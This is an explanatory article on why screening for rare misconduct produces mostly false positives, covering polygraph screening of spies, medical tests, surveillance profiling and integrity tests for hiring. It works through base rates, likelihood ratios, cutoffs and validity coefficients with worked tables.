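# Base rates and false positives when screening for rare catastrophic misconduct

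## What a screening test gets right and wrong

An organisation gives a screening test to everyone in a group to find the few who have a certain condition, have done a certain thing or are going to do it. Hospitals screen for cancer. Several US agencies screen their staff for spies with the polygraph, or lie detector, and some employers give applicants tests meant to predict theft. Developers of AI systems have a related problem when they test a model for dangerous behaviour before release. When the condition or behaviour is rare, a test can be far better than chance at distinguishing people who have it from people who don't, and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. The reason is arithmetical, as an example with invented numbers shows.

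Suppose an agency tests all 10,000 of its employees, 100 of whom have leaked secrets. The test flags 90% of the leakers and 10% of the innocent employees.

| | Offenders | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Cleared | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,080 people the test flags, 990 (92%) are innocent. The test wrongly flags only one innocent person in ten, but the agency employs 99 innocent people for every offender, so a tenth of the innocent employees far outnumber nine-tenths of the offenders.

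The four inner cells are called true positives (90), false positives (990), false negatives (10) and true negatives (8,910). Most measures of a test's performance are ratios between these cells. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council's scientific review of polygraph testing, defines such measures this way.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of those screened who have, or will show, the misconduct sought | 100 of 10,000, or 1% |
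| Sensitivity | Share of true offenders whom the test flags | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| False-positive rate | Share of innocent examinees whom the test flags | 990 of 9,900, or 10% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged examinees who are true offenders | 90 of 1,080, or 8.3% |
| False positive index | Innocent examinees flagged for each offender flagged | 990 to 90, or 11 |

Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both concern flagged offenders. Sensitivity is the chance that a guilty person is flagged. An agency with a flagged employee needs the positive predictive value, which is the chance that a flagged person is guilty. Calculating it from sensitivity with Bayes' theorem also requires the base rate. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) illustrates the difference with an imaginary detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human-written ones.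 If 1% of 10,000 essays are AI-written, the detector flags 95 of them along with 495 human-written essays, so about 16% of its flags are correct. If half the essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are correct.

Whether a test result is correct depends on what counts as an offence. In a US Department of Energy polygraph programme, 85 of the first 2,000 employees gave readings that called for further testing, and the department cleared all 85 after they admitted minor security lapses. The National Research Council reasoned that these were false positives if the programme was looking for spies, assuming that none of the 85 was hiding something worse. They were true positives if any lapse counted. But officials told the council that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed some minor lapse, so under the wider definition many of the employees who passed would be false negatives.

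### Moving the cutoff

Most tests yield a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff at which a result is flagged. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates why this is difficult, using pressure readings for diagnosing glaucoma, an eye disease. In its example, healthy eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 can come from either. Scores for dangerous and harmless air passengers also overlap, however accurate the algorithm, according to CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California.

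Because the two groups' scores overlap, moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The next table applies three cutoffs to the invented test, assuming that the scores of offenders and of innocent people follow bell curves of equal width.

| Cutoff | Offenders flagged | Offenders missed | Innocent people flagged | Innocent share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | about 4,020 | 98% |
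| As first set | 90 | 10 | 990 | 92% |
| High | 50 | 50 | about 50 | about half |

Lowering the cutoff catches nine more offenders but puts about 3,000 more innocent people under suspicion. If the agency raises it instead, nearly all innocent people avoid suspicion, but the test misses half the offenders. The best cutoff depends on how much harm each kind of error does. To reduce both errors at once, the agency would need a different test, one that produces less overlap between the scores of offenders and innocent people.

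A measure of the test itself has to be independent of the cutoff. The usual one is the accuracy index, A, which is the area under the curve of sensitivity plotted against false-positive rate for every possible cutoff. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect test. Swets and colleagues explain A more intuitively as the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. They also describe a radiologist who finds 80% of cancers while alarming 20% of healthy women, and who on a laxer cutoff would find 95% and alarm 50%. Under the bell-curve assumption, both pairs of figures correspond to an A of about 0.88, because only the cutoff has changed.

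By the same calculation, the invented test has an A of about 0.965, which is generous. The National Research Council judged that polygraph screening in the field cannot be expected to reach even 0.90. For an A of 0.90 and a base rate of 1%, the council calculated a false positive index of 21 when the cutoff is set to catch 80% of offenders, 7 for half, and 2 for a fifth.

The effective cutoff can also vary between interpreters without anyone deciding that it should. In a 1981 experiment by Szucko and Kleinmuntz, which the National Research Council describes, six experienced interpreters read the polygraph charts of the same 30 people, half of them guilty of a mock crime, and rated their confidence in each person's guilt on an eight-step scale. If all six had used the same step as the cutoff, the share of innocent people flagged would have ranged from 27% to 76%, depending on the interpreter.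 The council found little awareness in US agencies that the cutoff is a policy choice.

### Why the percentage correct misleads

The invented test classifies 9,000 of the 10,000 employees correctly, or 90%. An agency that cleared everyone without testing would be right about 9,900 of them, or 99%, but would catch no one.

In 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in predicting tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reconstructs the results of his 2,803 forecasts: 28 tornadoes correctly predicted, 72 false alarms, 23 tornadoes missed and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. Overall, 96.6% of the forecasts were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct.

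Finley's forecasts nonetheless had some skill. He predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes, a sensitivity of 55%, with a false-positive rate under 3%. That November, the logician C. S. Peirce proposed a fairer score, equivalent to sensitivity minus false-positive rate. Finley scores 0.52, while a forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores zero.

The percentage correct also changes with both the base rate and the cutoff. The National Research Council considered a hypothetical test with an A of 0.90, given to 10,000 laboratory employees, ten of them spies. As the cutoff rises, so that the test catches 80%, then 50%, then 20% of the spies, the percentage correct rises from 84 to 97 to 99.5, even though eight of the ten spies pass at the highest cutoff. In a group where half the members are guilty, the percentage correct instead falls from 82 to 73 to 60 at the same three cutoffs.

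*Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955) has long been psychologists' standard treatment of the problem; antecedent probability is another term for the base rate. A common requirement is that a test produce more correct decisions than predicting from the base rate alone. Taken literally, that requirement seems too harsh. The invented test fails it, yet narrows a search among 10,000 people to 1,080, including 90 of the 100 offenders. Whether that is worth 990 false alarms depends on how much harm each kind of error does, but a count of correct decisions treats all errors as equal.

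### Screening everyone and testing a suspect

Police who test a suspect already have some reason to think that person is guilty, while an agency that screens its whole staff has no such reason to suspect anyone in particular. Suppose the council's hypothetical test is set to catch 80% of the guilty. Among 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, it flags 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent ones, so 83% of the flags are correct. Among the 10,000 laboratory employees, it flags 8 spies and 1,598 loyal staff, so only about one flag in 200 is correct. The test and its cutoff are the same in both groups, but the results differ because other evidence had already narrowed the pool of suspects.

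For this reason, the National Research Council warned that anyone satisfied with the polygraph in criminal investigations should not assume it is fit for screening. The test is probably also less accurate in screening, because the questions are broader. An investigator can ask whether someone took a particular file home yesterday, but a screener has to ask questions such as whether the employee has ever revealed classified information. The council noted that both examinee and examiner may be unsure what a truthful answer would be.

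US law draws a similar line. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 generally forbids private employers to screen applicants or staff with lie detectors, according to the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008). Employers may still give a polygraph test to an employee they reasonably suspect of involvement in a specific incident that caused a loss, if the employee had access to the property. Security firms and drug manufacturers have limited exemptions for screening applicants to certain jobs. The Act does not cover federal, state or local governments.

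### Detecting a past act and predicting a future one

Swets and colleagues open their article with a list of diagnostic questions that includes "Is this person lying?" and "Will this individual commit violence?" The four cells apply to both questions, but "offender" means something different in each. A past act has either happened or not by the day of the test, even if it is hard to establish which. If the test predicts an act that nobody has committed yet, an offender is someone who will commit it within a stated period, and the base rate depends on how long that period is.

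Prediction also requires a link between what the test detects and what the person will do later. An agency that polygraphs job applicants asks about things like past drug use to judge whether they might later betray secrets. The National Research Council looked for an explicit and plausible theory connecting the two and found none in the polygraph literature.

Predictions are also hard to check. An employer that turns away every flagged applicant never learns how they would have behaved, so it cannot count its false positives. The council suggested comparing the scores of people who were hired with their later security violations, but knew of no study that had done so. A hospital that closely watches a flagged patient has a similar problem. If the patient does not become violent, the flag may have been false, or the watching may have prevented violence.

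### What a flag or a pass permits

Whoever runs a screen must decide what actions a flag or a pass justifies. In the invented example, a flag raises the chance that an employee is an offender from 1 in 100 to 1 in 12, which is a fair reason to look further but a poor reason to dismiss someone. If the test predicts future misconduct, even the people it correctly flags have not yet done anything. A pass lowers the chance from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 900. That is a real reduction, but 99% of the staff were innocent to begin with, and ten offenders are among those cleared.

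The UK government's guide *NHS screening explained* compares a screening test to a sieve. The people left in it have a higher chance of the condition and are offered further investigation, while those who pass through have a low chance but may still develop it later. The National Research Council likewise advised that agencies, if they screen with the polygraph at all, should treat a positive result only as a trigger for detailed investigation. It noted that doctors who screen for rare conditions usually have either a far more accurate first test or a more accurate follow-up test, and that polygraph examiners have neither. The council was also concerned about how agencies treated people who passed. It reported that some gave new employees who had passed the polygraph the same access to classified material as other staff before their background investigations were complete.

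## Estimating how rare the misconduct is and how many flags will be false

The invented agency in the previous section knew that 100 of its 10,000 employees had leaked secrets. A real agency has to estimate that number before it can say how many of its flags will be false. For rare misconduct, reasonable estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more.

### What to count

A base rate is specific to an act, a population and a period. The choice of act affects the rate most. In the Department of Energy's programme, for example, counting any security lapse would have made almost everyone with a clearance an offender.

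The base rate has to describe the people who will take the test. A rate from criminal investigations does not apply to a workforce, and a rate for job applicants may not apply to staff who have already passed a background check.

The number of people to count depends on the period, because misconduct starts and stops. Suppose ten people in a large workforce start spying each year and each continues for four years. On any given day, about 40 are active. Over a decade, about 140 are active at some point, the 40 who were spying at the start plus 100 newcomers. The relevant number is 40 for a test of current spying and 100 for a test that predicts who will start within ten years. If the examiner asks whether employees have ever spied, the count also includes those who stopped long ago.

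Whichever count the agency needs, its records contain only detected cases. The true number is the detected number divided by the share of cases that are detected, and that share is usually the hardest figure to find. An employer can estimate petty theft through an anonymous staff survey, but spies are unlikely to answer one honestly. The agency could investigate a random sample in depth, but if one employee in 4,000 is a spy, a sample of 10,000 would contain two or three on average, and the investigators would still have to recognise them.

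Researchers often leave out the base rate. Meehl and Rosen complained in 1955 that studies of psychological tests "virtually never" reported it. They wrote that without it, readers could hardly judge whether most published tests improved on predictions from past experience.

### A range for spies with security clearances

An estimate of how many US security-clearance holders pass secrets to a foreign power over ten years shows how wide the range can be. The inputs, including a population of four million clearance holders, are round assumptions of plausible size, not official counts.

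| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance holders | 4 million | 4 million |
| Convicted spies | 20 | 20 |
| Share of spies whom courts convict | 1 in 2 | 1 in 50 |
| All spies, convicted or not | 40 | 1,000 |
| Base rate | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 0.025% (1 in 4,000) |

Counting only espionage convictions would give a rate of 1 in 200,000, which is too low because some spies are never caught. Others may leave quietly or plead guilty to a lesser charge, such as mishandling documents.

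Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the share of offenders who are convicted, because the assumed shares differ by a factor of 25. Chance also affects a count as small as 20, but its effect is smaller. By the usual statistical formula, a count of 20 is compatible with a long-run average of about 12 to 31 per decade, a factor of two and a half. Staff turnover also matters less. If a tenth of clearance holders leave and are replaced each year, about eight million people hold a clearance at some point in the decade, which halves the base rate.

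The National Research Council's hypothetical laboratory had ten spies among 10,000 employees, a base rate of 0.1%. The same rate among four million clearance holders would mean 4,000 spies, and courts would have convicted one in 200 of them. The council chose its figure to illustrate the arithmetic, and a weapons laboratory may well attract more spies than the average cleared workplace. Still, its example makes the test look better than either estimate in the table would.

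### From the base rate to the odds after a flag

The calculation is simplest in odds, which compare the number of offenders with the number of innocent people. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99.

Let N be the number of people tested, b the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. The test then flags this many people of each kind:

- offenders: N × b × s
- innocent people: N × (1 − b) × f

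Dividing the first line by the second gives the odds that a flagged person is an offender. N cancels, which leaves

odds after a flag = b/(1 − b) × s/f.

The first fraction is the odds before the test. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more often the test flags an offender than an innocent person. Their product is the odds after a flag, which is the odds form of Bayes' theorem.

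The invented test flags 90% of leakers and 10% of innocent employees, so its likelihood ratio is 9. A flag multiplies the odds that an employee is a leaker by 9, from 1:99 to 9:99, or 1:11. This is the same as the 1 in 12 chance found earlier by counting. The false positive index, 11, is these odds reversed. A pass multiplies the odds by (1 − s)/(1 − f), which is one-ninth here, and so lowers them from 1:99 to 1:891.

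The rule also applies beyond tests on people. *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) recommends the odds form for judging whether a published finding is true. The likelihood ratio of a single unbiased study is its chance of detecting a real effect divided by its chance of reporting an effect that does not exist. With the conventional values of 80% and 5%, the ratio is 16.

*Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (Vrieze, 2016) applies the same test in two imaginary clinics. The test finds 87.5% of patients with a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those without it, a likelihood ratio of 8.75. A flagged patient has an 8% chance of having the disease in the clinic where 1% of patients have it, and a 74% chance in the clinic where 25% do.

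A second test multiplies the odds again if its errors are independent of the first test's. Vrieze adds a second test with a likelihood ratio of 14, and a patient in the high-rate clinic who is positive on both has a 98% chance of disease. By the same calculation, a patient in the low-rate clinic has a 55% chance. But Vrieze warns that independent tests are rare. If an innocent employee fails a polygraph test because questions about loyalty make her anxious, a second session will probably make her anxious too, so failing it adds little evidence.

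Repeated screening also gives innocent people more chances to be flagged. If an agency used the hypothetical test every year and its errors were independent from year to year, 41% of innocent employees would be flagged at least once within five years.

### How strong the evidence has to be

For a flagged person to be as likely guilty as innocent, the likelihood ratio must be as large as the prior odds against guilt. The last column of the next table gives the highest false-positive rate that allows this when the test catches 90% of offenders.

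| Base rate | Odds before a flag | Likelihood ratio needed for an even chance | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 9 | 10% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 99 | 0.91% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 999 | 0.09% |
| 0.001% | 1 to 99,999 | 99,999 | 0.0009% |

A person flagged by the invented test has an even chance of being an offender only where one person in ten is an offender. A stricter cutoff raises the likelihood ratio but misses more offenders. For the council's hypothetical test with an A of 0.90, the false positive indexes reported earlier imply a ratio of about 5 at the cutoff that catches 80% of offenders, 14 at the one that catches half, and 50 at the one that catches a fifth. At a base rate of 1%, most flagged people would be innocent at all three cutoffs.

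The estimates for clearance holders fall in the bottom two rows of the table or between them. If the government gave the invented test to all four million of them, the results would be as follows.

| | 40 spies | 1,000 spies |
|---|---|---|
| Spies flagged | 36 | 900 |
| Innocent people flagged | about 400,000 | about 400,000 |
| False positive index | about 11,000 | about 440 |

The number of spies is uncertain by a factor of 25, so the false positive index is too. In both columns, however, investigators would have to clear 400,000 innocent people.

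The government could learn almost nothing from the total number of flags about which column was right, since the two totals differ by 0.2%. The same problem arises at higher base rates. An agency that gets 1,080 flags from 10,000 employees, and believes its test flags 90% of offenders and 10% of innocent people, will infer that 1% of its staff are offenders. If the test actually flags 10.8% of innocent people, the agency would get 1,080 flags with no offenders.

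A screen that requires many suspicious signs at once can still flag many innocent people. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) considers a system that monitors 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited and payments made. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching a suspicious profile on any one attribute, and the system flags anyone who matches on at least 15. The chance of matching on 15 attributes named in advance is about 1 in 30 decillion (a decillion is 1 followed by 33 zeros). But the system counts matches on any 15 of the 1,000, and innocent people match on an average of five by chance. The false-positive rate is therefore 0.0226%, or about 226 people in a city of a million.

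That is still a very low rate, more than 400 times lower than the invented test's. Among four million clearance holders, the system would flag about 900 innocent people. We can generously assume that it would also flag every spy. Slightly more than half its flags would then be correct if there were 1,000 spies, but only one in 24 if there were 40. The uncertainty about the base rate therefore matters in practice for a test this specific, because most of the people flagged could be spies, or almost all could be loyal staff.

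### When clearing everyone gives more correct decisions

When a flag has a better than even chance of being correct, using the test produces more correct decisions than clearing everyone. Meehl and Rosen made that comparison the standard for an efficient test.

An agency that clears everyone is right about all the innocent people, a share of 1 − b. If it uses the test instead, it becomes right about the offenders whom the test flags, b × s, and wrong about the innocent people whom the test flags, (1 − b) × f. The test therefore yields more correct decisions only if

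b × s > (1 − b) × f.

More than half the flags are correct exactly when the base rate times the sensitivity exceeds the innocent share times the false-positive rate. The first product is the share of examinees who are flagged offenders, and the second is the share who are flagged innocents. For the invented test, the first is 0.9% and the second is 9.9%.

Military recruitment was one setting for such tests in the 1950s. Danielson and Clark (1954), in *A Personality Inventory for Induction Screening*, described a psychiatric questionnaire that they had validated at a basic training centre. They wanted it to cover more than the neurotic tendencies that most screening tests of the time measured. If 5% of recruits will prove unfit for psychiatric reasons, even a questionnaire that identifies all of them must flag fewer than 5.3% of the fit recruits to meet Meehl and Rosen's condition. If it identifies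 half of them, the limit is 2.6%.

Vrieze gives figures from a 1998 study by Arbisi and Ben-Porath for a real test, the F scale of the MMPI, which is a long personality questionnaire. The scale counts unusual answers, and psychologists treat a high score as a possible sign that someone is exaggerating symptoms. In the table, "Correct without the test" is the result of assigning everyone to the larger group.

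| Base rate | Cutoff | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Correct with the test | Correct without the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 90 | 100% | 32% | 82% | 55% |
| 45% | 100 | 97% | 20% | 88% | 55% |
| 16% | 90 | 100% | 32% | 74% | 84% |
| 16% | 100 | 100% | 19% | 84% | 84% |

With a cutoff of 90, the scale finds every case at both base rates. Compared with using no test, it raises the share of correct decisions by 27 percentage points when the base rate is 45%, but lowers it by 10 points when the base rate is 16%. At the 16% rate, raising the cutoff to 100 only makes the scale as accurate as using no test. Even 16% is far higher than anyone would expect for espionage.

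The same thing happens at the other extreme, when nearly everyone belongs to the group that the test is meant to identify. *Predictive validities* (2009) demonstrates this for admissions tests, where the base rate is the share of applicants who would succeed. As that share approaches 100%, any fallible test eventually makes more errors than deciding from the base rate alone. A test has the most room to improve on the base rate when the two groups are similar in size.

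The condition determines whether a flag, by itself, makes guilt more likely than innocence. An agency that considers a missed spy much worse than a wrongly suspected clerk can still reasonably use a test that fails the condition. A later section on setting the cutoff discusses cases where one error is worse than the other.

### Murphy's limits on detecting infrequent deception

In *Detecting Infrequent Deception* (1987), the psychologist Kevin Murphy applied similar reasoning to proposals for routine screening with the polygraph and devices like it. He developed equations for the accuracy such screening would need when few examinees are lying, and found that the required accuracy was far higher than even the devices' most enthusiastic supporters claimed. He concluded that the dispute over the devices' actual accuracy was irrelevant to their use in routine screening.

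According to Murphy, the base rate and the share of honest people who fail a test for deception are enough to determine the maximum share of its flags that can be correct. In the odds form, the likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, f. Sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/f. If 10% of honest people fail, at most 53% of flags can be correct when one examinee in ten is lying. The maximum falls to 34% at a base rate of 5%, and to 9% at 1%.

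Murphy called the limits "extremely restrictive" at base rates below 10%. Even if the test catches every liar, an employer who wants 90% of flags to be correct needs a false-positive rate of no more than 1.2% when 10% of examinees are lying, and no more than 0.11% when 1% are lying.

His conclusion that accuracy is irrelevant is right if a failed test is meant to count as proof. It is too strong if the test only selects people for a closer look, because a more accurate test then spares many innocent people from investigation. An appendix to the polygraph review compares tests at the cutoff that catches half the offenders. At any base rate, the false positive index is about three times as high for a test with an A of 0.80 as for one with an A of 0.90, about six times as high for 0.70, and about eight times as high for 0.60. If one person in 100 is an offender, using a test with an A of 0.80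 means investigating about 20 innocent people for each offender found, compared with 7 for an A of 0.90.

### Mistaking sensitivity for predictive value

*Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that Meehl and Rosen also noticed their colleagues mistaking a sign's sensitivity for its positive predictive value. A manager in the invented agency who made the same mistake would think a flagged employee was 90% likely to be a leaker, when the actual probability is 8.3%.

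The share of all employees who are flagged leakers equals the base rate times the sensitivity (1% × 90%), and also the share of employees flagged times the positive predictive value (10.8% × 8.3%). Both products are 0.9%. Sensitivity and positive predictive value are therefore equal only when the test flags exactly as many people as there are offenders. The invented test flags 10.8 times as many, so its sensitivity is 10.8 times its positive predictive value.

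Psychologists later produced the error in many experiments, but mostly with hypothetical problems. In some studies, people used the base rates that the experimenter supplied, but irrelevant base rates also swayed their judgments. *Equating Inverse Probabilities* tested for the error in conditions closer to those that Meehl and Rosen had observed, with participants who were trying to be accurate and supplied the base rates themselves. By the identity above, anyone who gives the two conditional probabilities the same value should also believe that the sign and the category are equally common. The participants equated the conditional probabilities but not the overall ones, so their answers were inconsistent with one another, and a wrong belief about the base rate could not explain the error.

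In a problem that *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* adapts from a study by Eddy, 1% of women at a routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of those with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. These figures give a woman with a positive mammogram a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but Eddy found that even physicians often failed to combine them correctly.

One response is to stop giving doctors the number they misread. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) argues that sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears) do not inform clinical decisions. It favours predictive values because a clinician knows the test result and wants to know whether the patient is ill, never the reverse.

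Clinicians do need the predictive value, but it is only valid for the base rate at which it was measured. Researchers often validate a test on equal numbers of offenders and innocent people. In that kind of study, 90% of the invented test's flags would be correct, and an agency that copied this figure into its guidance would overstate the share of correct flags by a factor of nearly 11. It is safer to report the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, and to calculate the predictive value separately for each group tested.

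### If nobody knows the base rate

All of these calculations take the base rate as given. Its equivalent in medicine is the pre-test probability, a doctor's estimate of the chance of disease before the test result arrives. Critics object that this estimate is subjective. *Subjectivity of pre-test probability value* replies that doctors can use Bayes' theorem without committing to purely personal probabilities. It describes the estimate as intersubjective, meaning that a community shares it.

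That defence is more convincing for common diseases than for espionage. Doctors see many patients and often learn which of them were ill, so they can correct a shared estimate from experience. Security officers who have all studied the same few convictions may agree closely on a figure and all be wrong, because none of them knows about the spies who were never caught.

An agency that doesn't know the base rate can sometimes work backwards. It decides how many people it is willing to investigate for each offender it finds, then calculates the lowest base rate at which the test would meet that limit. Suppose it will investigate up to 100 people to find one spy. The odds that a flagged person is a spy must then be at least 1 to 99. The invented test multiplies odds by 9, so the odds before the flag must be at least 1 to 891, a base rate of about 0.11%. Both estimates for clearance holders are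 well below that, so the agency can reject the test without knowing whether there are 40 spies or 1,000.

If the agency is willing to investigate 1,000 people for each spy, the break-even base rate drops to about 0.011%, or 440 spies among the four million. That is within the estimated range, so the decision now depends on the true base rate, which the agency doesn't know. It could try to narrow the range or look for a test with a higher likelihood ratio.

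### If accuracy differs between groups

The calculation also applies the sensitivity and false-positive rate from one group of people to another. Vrieze does this explicitly, using the same two figures for both clinics because they "do not depend on the base rate". That is true arithmetically, but groups with different base rates usually differ in other ways too, and some of those differences affect how well a test works.

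Researchers can measure a test's sensitivity only on offenders they know about, who may be the easiest to catch. Suppose the invented test flags 90% of careless leakers but only 30% of careful ones, and nine in ten leakers are careful. If researchers tried it on convicted leakers, nearly all of whom were careless, they would measure a sensitivity close to 90%. The true sensitivity is 36%, which lowers the likelihood ratio from 9 to 3.6. At a base rate of 1%, the false positive index rises from 11 to about 28.

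Innocent people also differ in their exposure to chance matches. In Pollanen's surveillance model, the disparity in false alerts between groups grows much faster than the difference in exposure. Suppose that a tenth of a city's innocent residents travel constantly and have a 1% chance of matching on each attribute, twice the usual rate. They average ten chance matches instead of five, which is much closer to the threshold of 15. By Pollanen's formula, the system would flag about 8% of them, compared with 0.0226% of everyone else. In a city of a million, travellers would account for roughly 98% of the false alerts.

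A flag is therefore weaker evidence against a traveller. Even if the system catches every offender, its likelihood ratio is about 4,400 for most residents and about 12 for travellers. An agency that used one average figure for the whole city would put far too much trust in flags against travellers, whom it flags most often.

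## Turning a validity coefficient into hiring errors

The calculations so far start from a sensitivity and a false-positive rate, but publishers of hiring tests usually report a validity coefficient instead. This is the correlation between applicants' scores and their later conduct or performance. A coefficient of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Most hiring tests fall in the lower half of that range. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts the highest average validity for predicting job performance at 0.42, for structured interviews.

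A validity coefficient is hard to picture. Allred, in *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, illustrates it with invented scores for groups of 1,000 workers, roughly half of whom succeed in the job. With a validity of 0.52, 79% of the highest-scoring workers succeed, compared with 14% of the lowest-scoring. With a validity of 0.19, the figures are 67% and 41%. An employer worried about theft or sabotage needs similar figures for jobs in which 95% or 99.9% of workers behave well.

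### The Taylor-Russell model

In 1939, H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables that convert a validity coefficient into the share of accepted applicants who will succeed. The tables require two other numbers: the selection ratio, which is the share of applicants whom the employer accepts, and the success rate, which is the share of all applicants who would do well if hired. When the outcome is misconduct, the success rate is 1 minus the base rate. (Taylor and Russell's own "base rate" is the share who succeed, the reverse of the usage here.)

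The model gives each applicant a test score X and a later level of conduct Y. Each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two are jointly normal with correlation r. The employer accepts everyone whose score is at least a, and a worker succeeds if his or her conduct is at least c. The result, as given in personnelSelectionUtility's *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, the guide to a statistical software package, is

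share of accepted applicants who succeed = P(X ≥ a and Y ≥ c) / P(X ≥ a).

In the guide's first example, half of all applicants would succeed if hired, and the employer uses a test with a validity of 0.35 to accept a fifth of all applicants. About 70% of those accepted succeed.

The top of the fraction takes a computer or a printed table, but the reasoning behind it is short. Among people with the same score x, conduct follows a slightly narrower bell curve, with mean r·x and standard deviation √(1 − r²). The chance that one of them offends is therefore

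Φ((c − r·x) / √(1 − r²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Take a validity of 0.30 and a base rate of 5%, which puts c at −1.645. An applicant with an average score has a 4.2% chance of offending. The chance is 13.7% for someone two standard deviations below average and 0.9% for someone two above. Averaging these chances over everyone accepted gives the share of offenders among the new hires.

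The next table applies the model to 10,000 applicants for 5,000 jobs, again with a validity of 0.30.

| Success rate | Offenders who apply | Offenders hired at random | Offenders hired with the test | Fall in offenders hired | Harmless people among the 5,000 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,015 | 19% | 2,015 (40%) |
| 95% | 500 | 250 | 130 | 48% | 4,630 (93%) |
| 99.9% | 10 | 5 | 1.5 | 71% | 4,991 (99.8%) |

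Employers are mainly interested in the fifth column. Sackett takes this view in *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection*, asking whether a workforce chosen with the test misbehaves less than one chosen without it. By that standard, a validity of 0.30 is useful, and its relative benefit grows as misconduct gets rarer. The last column matters more to applicants. When one person in 1,000 would offend, the employer rejects 584 harmless applicants for each offender it rejects.

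A better test would barely change the last column. With 500 offenders among the applicants and 5,000 people to reject, even a perfect test must reject 4,500 harmless people, or 90% of those rejected, while a test with no validity would reject 4,750, or 95%. The base rate and the selection ratio set these limits, regardless of the test's validity.

If the success rate is 95% and the employer accepts 90% of applicants, it rejects about 877 harmless people instead of 4,630, but the share of offenders among its hires falls only from 5% to 4.2%.

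### What the normal curve assumes about rare offenders

The relative benefit rises from 19% to 71% down the table, although the validity stays at 0.30, because the model treats rare misconduct as the extreme end of a single scale. The worst 0.1% of workers are further from average in conduct than the worst 5%, so their expected test scores are also lower, and the test separates them better from everyone else. A validity of 0.30 corresponds to an accuracy index, A, of about 0.64 when half the applicants would offend, 0.68 when 5% would, and 0.77 when 0.1% would.

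That may be wrong for a grave offence. Suppose 5% of applicants are unscrupulous enough to commit a large fraud, but only one in 50 of them, by chance, gets the opportunity. The base rate is again 0.1%. The offenders' scores now resemble those of the whole unscrupulous group, so the test reduces the number of offenders hired by 48%, rather than the 71% the model predicted.

The model can also understate how well a test identifies offenders. If the employer rejected only the ten lowest scorers out of 10,000, under the model they would include an average of 0.15 of the ten offenders. A test with one question that only would-be embezzlers answer oddly could catch far more offenders with the same overall correlation.

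Data from an ordinary validation study cannot show which is right, because a correlation among a few hundred workers depends mostly on people far from the extremes. Allred constructs two sets of scores that both have a validity of 0.65. In one, everyone with a high score performs well, while low scorers range from terrible to excellent. In the other, low scorers all perform badly and high scorers vary. An employer that accepts the upper half of the score range hires almost no failures in the first case and many in the second. The personnelSelectionUtility guide therefore advises users to treat normality as an assumption and to check how much the answer changes without it. For an offence that one worker in 1,000 commits, the answer depends mostly on that assumption.

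### Why a rare outcome keeps the correlation low

Many employers reduce the score to pass or fail, and the outcome is often just as coarse: either the company caught the worker stealing or it did not. The correlation between two yes/no variables, which statisticians call phi, comes straight from the four cells:

phi = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √(flagged × cleared × offenders × innocent),

where TP, TN, FP and FN are the true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives.

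Phi can reach 1 only if the test flags exactly the offenders and nobody else. A test that flags more people than there are offenders must flag some innocent people, however good it is. If q is the share flagged, b is the base rate and q is larger than b, the highest possible phi is

√( b(1 − q) / (q(1 − b)) ).

For a test that fails half the applicants, this ceiling is 1.00 at a base rate of 50%, 0.23 at 5% and 0.03 at 0.1%. The model test with a validity of 0.30 would have phis of 0.19, 0.11 and 0.02 at those base rates. Even the invented test from the earlier sections has a phi of only 0.26, against a ceiling of 0.29.

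So a phi of 0.08 may come from a poor test of something common or a fair test of something rare. To judge a published coefficient, readers need to know whether the researchers calculated it from raw scores or pass/fail results, and how many offenders were in the sample.

### Five studies in which everyone was hired

Integrity tests are questionnaires that employers use to identify applicants likely to steal or misbehave at work. Overt tests ask directly about dishonesty, such as whether taking small items home from work is stealing. Personality-based tests ask less obvious questions, such as how often the applicant blushes. Interest in integrity tests grew after the 1988 federal ban on most private polygraph screening. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, reviewed the evidence in *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990) and estimated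 that 5,000 to 6,000 American businesses used the tests.

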